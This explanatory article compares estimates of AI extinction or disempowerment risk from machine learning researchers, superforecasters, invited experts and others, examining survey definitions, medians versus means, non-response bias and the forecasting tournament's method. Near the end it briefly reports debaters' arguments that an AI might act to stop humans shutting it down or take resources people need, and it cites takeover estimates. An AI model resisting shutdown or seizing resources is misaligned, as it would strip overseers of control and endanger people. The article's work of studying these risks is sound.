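# How machine learning researchers' estimates of AI extinction risk compare with those of other groups

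## What does an AI extinction estimate measure, and whose estimates are compared?

An AI extinction estimate is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or, in many versions of the question, permanently end humanity's control over its own future. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two routes that experts mostly have in mind: people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. The longest series of such estimates began in 2016, when the research project AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published papers in machine learning, the field behind today's AI systems. Its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers further waves in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Tournament organisers, pollsters and journalists have put similar questions to other groups, and the answers differ widely. Part of that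 disagreement is only apparent, because people are estimating the probability of different events.

### Degrees of belief

An estimate of AI extinction risk is a subjective probability, which means a degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone who says 10% is about as confident that extinction will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking. The estimate is subjective because there are no past cases to count, and there would be none whatever the risk, since nobody would be left to record one. By contrast, a forecaster estimating the chance of a terrible natural plague before 2100 can start from several centuries of plague records.

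In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and practised forecasters debated global dangers. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two groups gave similar answers where clear past data existed and disagreed about events without precedent. The specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the forecasters put it at about 0.4%. Human survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about which group was closer, because the specialists gave that outcome about 97% and the forecasters about 99.6%, a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1 in the forecasters' favour.

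Some critics conclude that claims about AI extinction risk fall outside science. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to proof or disproof. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who himself gives an estimate of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is making "a wild guess". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods accepts much of this criticism and treats the answers as rough estimates. It defends collecting them because policymakers rely on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and because the answers refute the common assertion that nobody who works in AI is worried. The second reason is stronger, since it requires only that respondents answer sincerely, not that they forecast well.

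Insiders call the number "p(doom)", with p for probability. The term started in online circles that debated AI risk long before the subject was fashionable, and it spread widely in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. As Scribner points out, speakers differ on what "doom" means. Some mean that every human dies, others that civilisation collapses or humans lose control over society. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance that something "goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...". People often repeat his figure as a forecast of extinction, but a disaster of that description could leave most people alive.

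### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Extinction ordinarily means the death of all humans. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Scripps News that by extinction he means "the last human drawing the last breath". FRI used a slightly looser definition in the XPT, counting any fall of the world population below 5,000.

Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People could survive it, possibly in large numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is an outcome of this kind whether or not deaths follow.

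The main question in the AI Impacts survey covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", to capture every scenario that amounts to the end of humanity. Because the question combines the two outcomes, the answers don't show how much of the probability is for extinction alone. AI Impacts sees some evidence that this share is low, because several respondents wrote in risks other than extinction when they had the chance. Reporting the survey result as "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents claimed.

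FRI's surveys define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since even the deaths from the Mongol conquests and the Black Death were spread over decades. Other surveys use much lower thresholds. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* covers a survey of 272 experts that counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, and the experts put the probability of harm on that scale from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5%. That figure would look extremely pessimistic if it were placed beside an extinction estimate without its definition.

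A simple rule connects these outcomes. If one event cannot happen without another also happening, the second is at least as probable as the first. For the AI Impacts question the arithmetic is

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction),

and because the last term cannot be negative, the left side cannot be smaller than P(extinction). Extinction stands in the same relation to catastrophe, because an event that kills everyone kills more than a tenth of them. (Only a decline below 5,000 drawn out over generations, with few births and no mass killing, would slip past FRI's five-year limit.) Between disempowerment and catastrophe there is no such order. Humanity could lose control without mass death, or lose a billion people and recover.

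Suppose a respondent assigns a 2% chance to extinction, 4% to permanent disempowerment in which nearly everyone lives, and 3% to a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves the rest in charge. She would answer 2% if asked about extinction, 6% if asked the AI Impacts question, and 5% if asked about catastrophe as FRI defines it. All three answers reflect the same beliefs, but someone reading them in a newspaper could think they came from three people who disagree.

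### Deadlines and conditions

The same rule applies to time. Nobody can consistently give extinction within a century a higher probability than extinction at any point in the future. Many public statements leave out the deadline. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of approximately 50% for extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no period stated. Without a period, it is hard to know how far he disagrees with someone who says 10% for the next ten years.

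Respondents as a group sometimes give a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event that includes it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave of the AI Impacts survey, in which the typical answer was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general and 10% when it was human inability to control AI, a narrower cause. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the researchers assigned the wordings at random, and two random groups of that size should hold much the same beliefs. People who produce a rough figure in a few seconds may be inconsistent by a factor of two.

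Some estimates are also conditional, meaning that they give a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. In another question of the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

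To turn a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, a reader also needs to know how likely the condition is and how large the risk would be without it. Suppose someone gives extinction a 20% chance if AI overtakes humans by 2040 and 2% if it does not, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The condition can matter a lot even for people who see little danger. In FRI's follow-up survey to the XPT, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the practised forecasters' median forecast rose from 0.38% to 1% when they had to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, would exist by 2070.

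### Median and mean

Survey teams reduce hundreds of answers to one or two figures, and the choice of figure can triple the result. Suppose five people answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 86 ÷ 5 = 17.2%. If the highest answer changes from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 23.2% and the median stays at 5%.

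Real answers follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. For the general question in the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues give a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because an answer can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it, so very worried respondents pull the mean up. Survey teams therefore report both figures. The median is the view of a middling respondent, while the mean also reflects how alarmed the most worried minority is. Neither figure shows whether the group agrees, and in this survey the respondents plainly disagreed.

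### The five groups

The machine learning researchers in this comparison have published in at least one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach from this group to take part in its survey, whatever their subfield, and in 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people. They know the technology firsthand, but as Grace and colleagues stress, AI Impacts did not choose them for their skill at prediction.

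Superforecasters are generalists who qualify by having made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about events a few years away. In the XPT, they debated with invited specialists, who were not equivalent to the machine learning researchers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, met only a fraction of the participants and noticed nobody among them with substantial machine learning expertise.

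AI safety researchers work mainly on reducing severe risks from advanced AI. They tend to be at least somewhat concerned about those risks, since someone who thinks the danger negligible has little reason to choose the work. The leaders and staff of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, see unreleased systems before others do and have money and reputation at stake in what the public believes about those systems. To estimate the general public's views, pollsters survey a sample of adults, weight it to resemble the population and usually offer a choice of phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of asking for a percentage.

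The groups overlap, and some people belong to three of them. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, so he is both a safety researcher and a company employee. If he published a paper at one of the conferences AI Impacts draws names from, he would be on its mailing list too. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and listing it under both safety researchers and company employees would count him twice. Among machine learning researchers as a whole, the overlap looks small. AI Impacts reasons that safety researchers are probably less than 10.3% of respondents, because only 10.3% claimed a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and nearly all safety researchers would. Company researchers are probably scarce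 in the 2024 sample as well, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws names from, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio notes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Headline estimates run from well under 1%, among superforecasters, to near certainty. The median machine learning researcher's estimate was 5% in 2022 and 2023, and 10% in the survey wave that AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio. Amodei's range for a civilisational disaster reaches 25%, and individual safety researchers' estimates run from Hubinger's 10% or more to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, cited by Scribner. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That figure is a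 share of people, not a probability. Once differences in the event, deadline and conditions are accounted for, what explains any remaining gaps, and whose estimates deserve more weight?

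## What do machine learning researchers estimate?

Almost every figure that people quote for machine learning researchers comes from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). A small shift in opinion was enough to double its median from 5% to 10% in the 2024 wave. The larger uncertainty comes from the researchers who did not respond, about nine in ten of those invited to the latest wave.

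### How the survey works

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published papers. In 2022 it invited people who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The wider selection does not seem to have changed the results much. Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports, the organisers wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained for analysis after they removed people invited by mistake.

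AI Impacts reveals little about its survey's content before people agree to take part, because an invitation to a survey about extinction would mostly attract people with strong views on it. It also pays respondents, which gives researchers with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

Surveys that don't guard against self-selection can produce very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the general ESPAI question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the median for machine learning researchers, and its mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which may explain part of the gap, but the wording and answer format also differed slightly from the original, and AI had advanced for more than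 two years between the surveys.

Every ESPAI respondent gets a question about the long-run results of very advanced AI. Each then gets one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random so that AI Impacts can measure how much the wording matters.

### The three extinction questions

The general question is how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment of humanity. The second version covers the same outcome, but only when caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third is the general question with a deadline of 100 years, which AI Impacts introduced in 2023. Grace and colleagues report the following results for the 2023 survey and the one before it.

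| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 2022 results come from only 149 answers, so sampling error alone gives any share near one half a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. The much larger 2023 sample produced the same two medians. Oddly, the narrower cause got the higher median in both years, so this is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

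Several published accounts have misreported the means. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2% in 2023, but IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the median, 5%, as the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year question and calls it extinction risk, although the question also covers disempowerment.

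Limiting the question to the next century lowered the mean estimate only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Different people answered the two versions, so the comparison is rough, but taken at face value it means that about nine-tenths of the risk that researchers see, on average, falls within the next century.

### Long-run outcomes from 2012 to 2023

All respondents are asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that outdo human workers at every task, will arrive. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is the oldest measure in the series. The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for the best fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

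In a separate 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used the same five categories. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (about 20%) took part. Grace and colleagues quote the medians from that survey, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the ESPAI medians and means, based on 2,704 responses.

| Long-run result | Zhang and colleagues, 2019, median | ESPAI 2023, median | ESPAI 2023, mean |
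|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The 2% from 2019 should be compared with the 5% in this table, because comparing it with the 10% from the 2024 general question would mix a change of opinion with a change of question. Even in that comparison with the 5%, Zhang and colleagues' respondents were more optimistic at both ends of the scale than ESPAI's in 2023. Their median for the worst outcome was also below the 5% that AI Impacts had found in 2016, and the reason is not obvious. The two teams surveyed similar populations, but when most people choose small round numbers, a modest difference in who replies can move a median from 5% to 2%.

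In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Even so, 48% of this group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, as did 58% of all respondents.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050, and the experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. The 2023 ESPAI means for the two bad categories add up to 27%, which is fairly close. Neither total is an extinction estimate, since "bad" includes many outcomes that people would survive.

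### The rise to 10% in 2024

Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question in the 2024 wave, and the Czech site SMARTmania gives the same figures, rounded. The 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions of the question gave a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. This can happen because very few respondents in 2023 gave answers between 5% and 10%. The median that year was 5%, so at least half of respondents answered 5% or less, and another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% in between. A small increase in the share answering 10% or more was therefore enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

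When the three versions for 2023 are pooled and weighted by the number of answers, 46.5% of respondents gave an estimate of 10% or above. The 2024 figure was 51%, which is 4.5 points higher. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points, so there was probably a real change among the people who answered. It is less clear whether opinion changed in the field as a whole. The response rate dropped from 15% to 10%, and a different mix of respondents could produce a shift this large without anybody changing their mind.

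Researchers' risk estimates have not consistently risen as they have come to expect powerful AI sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date at which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability they gave to extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the 2024 wave, the expected date moved another five years closer, to 2042.

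The older median, from 2023, is still in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 AI models' answers to the general question with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. The 10% in the title is twice the researchers' median from that wave but equal to the median from the 2024 wave.

Even the newer data date from December 2024, so they don't capture researchers' reactions to the events of 2025 and 2026. A more recent but much weaker poll by the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, including people who had only contributed to preprints. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly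 half (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. These answers cannot update the 10% estimate because respondents rated the plausibility of a major risk, not the probability of extinction.

### The researchers who did not answer

The response rate for AI Impacts' survey was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried the field is, a problem known as non-response bias.

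One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey, questioned the response rate and doubted that so broad a group could all be experts. Another replied that the organizers set out to sample machine learning researchers and never claimed that these researchers had special knowledge of risk. This answers the second objection but not the first.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects instead to how AI Impacts frames its questions. The article places the survey within effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. The movement's critics think it distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant-makers that support work on catastrophic AI risks, paid for the research. A funder's interests can influence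 which questions a survey includes, but they are a poor explanation for the answers. Grace and colleagues have also published the full questionnaire and the anonymised data for others to check.

Roughly one in ten researchers responded to the 2024 wave, and 51% of those who did put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from about 5%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower number, to about 95%, if every one would have given at least 10%. Narrowing this range requires information about the people who didn't respond.

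Grace and colleagues offer several arguments that the bias is small. The first is that the response rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and its results predict a rate of about 10% for a mailing list of more than 20,000 people. This shows that the AI Impacts survey was not unusually poor, but it is not evidence about bias, because a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample.

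The surveys have better evidence about people who dropped out partway. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Across the three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, 2,637 of 2,778 respondents (95%) gave an answer. In 2024, 1,489 of 1,580 (94%) did. So researchers did not leave in large numbers when the subject came up, and any serious distortion must have arisen earlier, when people decided whether to open the survey.

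The survey's vague invitation helps keep researchers' opinions of AI risk from affecting who responds, but this protection may be weakening. AI Impacts notes that the report on the first wave was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017 and that every wave since has attracted substantial attention. A researcher who recognises the survey knows what it will ask. Grace and colleagues also compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar, but they could only compare traits visible from outside, which exclude non-respondents' opinions of AI risk.

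Grace and colleagues' most direct reply is that only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so overrepresenting them in the sample would raise the results. But the 10.3% are too few to account for most of the worry. Even if all of them answered 10% or more to the general question in 2023, leaving them out would lower the share of such answers only from 47% to about 41%.

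Among researchers who haven't thought much about the matter, those who feel vaguely uneasy may be more likely to respond than those who think the topic silly. The reverse could also happen, if sceptics respond to register their dissent. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to respond in 2024 as everyone else (about 15% against 7.5%), they would make up 34% of the field, rather than the 51% found among respondents, and the median would drop below 10%. If they were four times as likely to respond, they would still make up about 21% of the field.

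Only an extreme pattern of non-response would overturn the finding that a large minority of machine learning researchers takes the risk of extinction or disempowerment seriously. The exact median is much less certain, because whether it is 5% or 10% depends on the answers of a few percent of respondents, and non-response could easily shift the result by more than that.

Surveys by other teams give the first claim some support. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, so low participation is an even bigger weakness in this survey. However, a different team ran it, and respondents did not have to give a percentage.

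Only people who publish at the six venues receive an invitation, so the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, and a higher response rate would not fix that. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the median, because company researchers see more advanced systems than academics do but have also chosen to help build them. The 10% figure describes researchers who publish at these venues and may not hold for staff at the leading companies.

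### Why so few name extinction as their main concern

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about their main concern. Only about 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This seems at first to conflict with a survey in which half of the respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

The two surveys measured different things. In ESPAI, AI Impacts asked how probable a named outcome was, so every respondent had to consider it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about respondents' main concern, which allows only one answer and favours whatever comes to mind first. A researcher who puts a 10% chance on human extinction at some point and is nearly certain that AI-generated misinformation is already damaging elections could sincerely answer "10%" to the first question and "misinformation"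 to the second. Only researchers who rank extinction above every other concern would appear among the 3%.

ESPAI's own results show the same pattern. In another part of the 2024 survey, respondents rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. About 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The shares were lower for the two scenarios closest to the extinction question, at 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe. The thirty-year limit probably lowers these two shares, because some respondents expect the danger to come later.

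The 3% is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. It does not show that they consider the risk negligible, since they were not asked how likely extinction is. The 2023 wave of ESPAI found a similar split when it presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

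## What do superforecasters and invited experts estimate?

AI Impacts asks thousands of researchers for a quick, private answer. In FRI's 2022 XPT, 169 people instead had about four months to study the dangers, debate them in teams and revise their forecasts. The debate barely changed either group's forecasts, and at the end the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

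### How the tournament worked

The economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, planned the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that most existing estimates were one person's guess, and that people defined the danger so differently that their numbers couldn't be compared. FRI spent about six months writing definitions before asking for any forecasts.

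The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some summaries swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The superforecasters had earned the title on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, mostly within a year or two. Everyone went through four stages:

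1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters formed teams with other superforecasters, experts formed teams with experts from all the fields, and both revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and participants revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

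Participants also had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words. All of them answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI system.

Accuracy is hard to reward when a question takes 78 years to resolve and nobody may be alive to receive the reward. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. If the experts' median was 3%, someone who had predicted 2.5% would score higher than someone who had predicted 10%, whatever either of them believed about extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, cites evidence that people who do well on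 this measure also forecast short-range events well, but nobody knows whether the same holds for events decades away.

FRI also paid for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

### Who the invited experts were

The 80 experts came from fields including AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. Only about 30 counted as AI experts, and the 3% is the median of 29 answers. By comparison, 1,321 machine learning researchers answered the general extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

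The experts also qualified differently from the machine learning researchers. Karger describes them as people who publish reports in their field or have a strong record of industry work on its frontier topics. According to the full report, as quoted by commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. A researcher could qualify as an AI expert by writing about the dangers of AI without ever having trained a model, which fits Peter McCluskey's impression that nobody he met had substantial machine learning expertise.

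About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is only a rough sign of prior interest in existential risk. The 42% also covers experts from every field, so the share among the AI experts may differ. Still, a group with this background has probably met the arguments for AI risk before and found them more convincing than the average AI researcher would.

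Self-selection could have biased both groups in either direction. Karger suspects some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong, which would leave the remaining superforecasters more worried than superforecasters in general.

Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters, at rates of 51% and 19% according to one commenter. The commenter suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This is speculation, since FRI would have needed personality tests to check it. The 3% estimate is still not very reliable, because there were few AI experts to begin with and so many experts left.

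### What they estimated

Hadshar reports these medians from the end of the tournament:

| Event and group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

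People sometimes quote other figures instead. In one passage of his interview, Karger gives AI extinction estimates of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause. Elsewhere in the interview he gives the correct figures of 3% and 0.38%.

The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters' by 2100, about 37 times by 2050, and 200 times by 2030. The experts expected more than a third of the century's extinction risk to fall before 2050, while the superforecasters expected less than a tenth of it by then.

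The two groups disagreed much less about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate for 2100 by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance that an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill nearly everyone. That chance is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. It is rough because the estimates are medians, and the middle respondent may be a different person on each question. Most of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates therefore comes from how likely they thought AI was to cause mass death.

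The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks but not all. Both groups gave natural causes such as asteroid impacts about a 0.004% chance of ending humanity by 2100, but the nuclear experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons was around seven times the superforecasters'. FRI also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Someone's answer about AI may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile civilisation is.

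Superforecasters rated AI the most likely cause of extinction but not of catastrophe. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. A nuclear war could easily kill a tenth of humanity but would very probably leave more than 5,000 people alive. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI ranked higher for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

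Superforecasters still considered AI risk important despite their low estimates. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, in dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI risk was underfunded at its current budget, even though nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

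### How far individuals differed

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. According to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of estimates for AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, after he left out seven people. In an exchange included in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an FRI analyst puts the highest first-stage estimate from a superforecaster at 21.9% for extinction by 2030. The lowest was zero, a strange answer from a skilled forecaster because it means that no evidence could change their mind.

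A commenter on the same post asked how to reconcile the XPT results with those of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Thirteen of its members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because people could survive a takeover and because the Samotsvety figure assumes that no catastrophe of any kind happens before advanced AI capable of strategic planning exists. But the gap is so large that the two groups probably do disagree, and forecasters with good records evidently don't all put the risk below 1%.

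Within the XPT, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave the lowest estimates. Among the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. These lower figures deserve more weight than the main ones if people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future, but there are good reasons for doubt. The expert figure rests on five people. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, also reports no correlation between participants'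 short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

### Estimates that assume human-level AI

The superforecasters might have given low estimates only because they doubted that powerful enough AI would exist in time. In the follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. FRI defined AGI in that survey as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world just as profoundly. It then asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

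| Median extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row is lower than the main results because it includes only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who took part in the follow-up. The superforecasters' 1% should therefore be compared with 0.225%, not the more familiar 0.38%. Both groups raised their estimates, but the experts' median for 2100 was still six times the superforecasters', so doubt about whether AGI would arrive can't explain most of the gap. Extending the deadline to 2200 narrowed the gap more, which again suggests that superforecasters expected any danger to come later.

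The increase is hard to interpret because, as Hadshar quotes the follow-up question, FRI asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament itself, the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields, with no assumption about AGI. Anyone who took the follow-up question literally could have repeated their earlier estimate for extinction from any cause. The AGI assumption may therefore have changed people's minds less than the table suggests.

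### Four months of debate

Teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive this century, and then about how it could kill everyone. Participants with low estimates stressed that this would be difficult in practice, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little from hunting them down, and humans would fight back. Those with high estimates listed possible means, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

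They also disagreed about AI systems' motives and how much control people would give them. Some thought an AI would have reason to stop people from shutting it down, or would use up resources that humans need to live. Others answered that AI systems would have no ill intent and might look for resources in space. The optimists expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems because the risk would be obvious, while the pessimists expected people to hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient.

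Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side "materially moved the other's views", despite the prizes for good arguments. This is surprising if the participants were ideal reasoners, because someone who learns that many careful, well-informed people hold a very different view should normally move at least a little towards it, unless they have a specific reason to think those people are mistaken.

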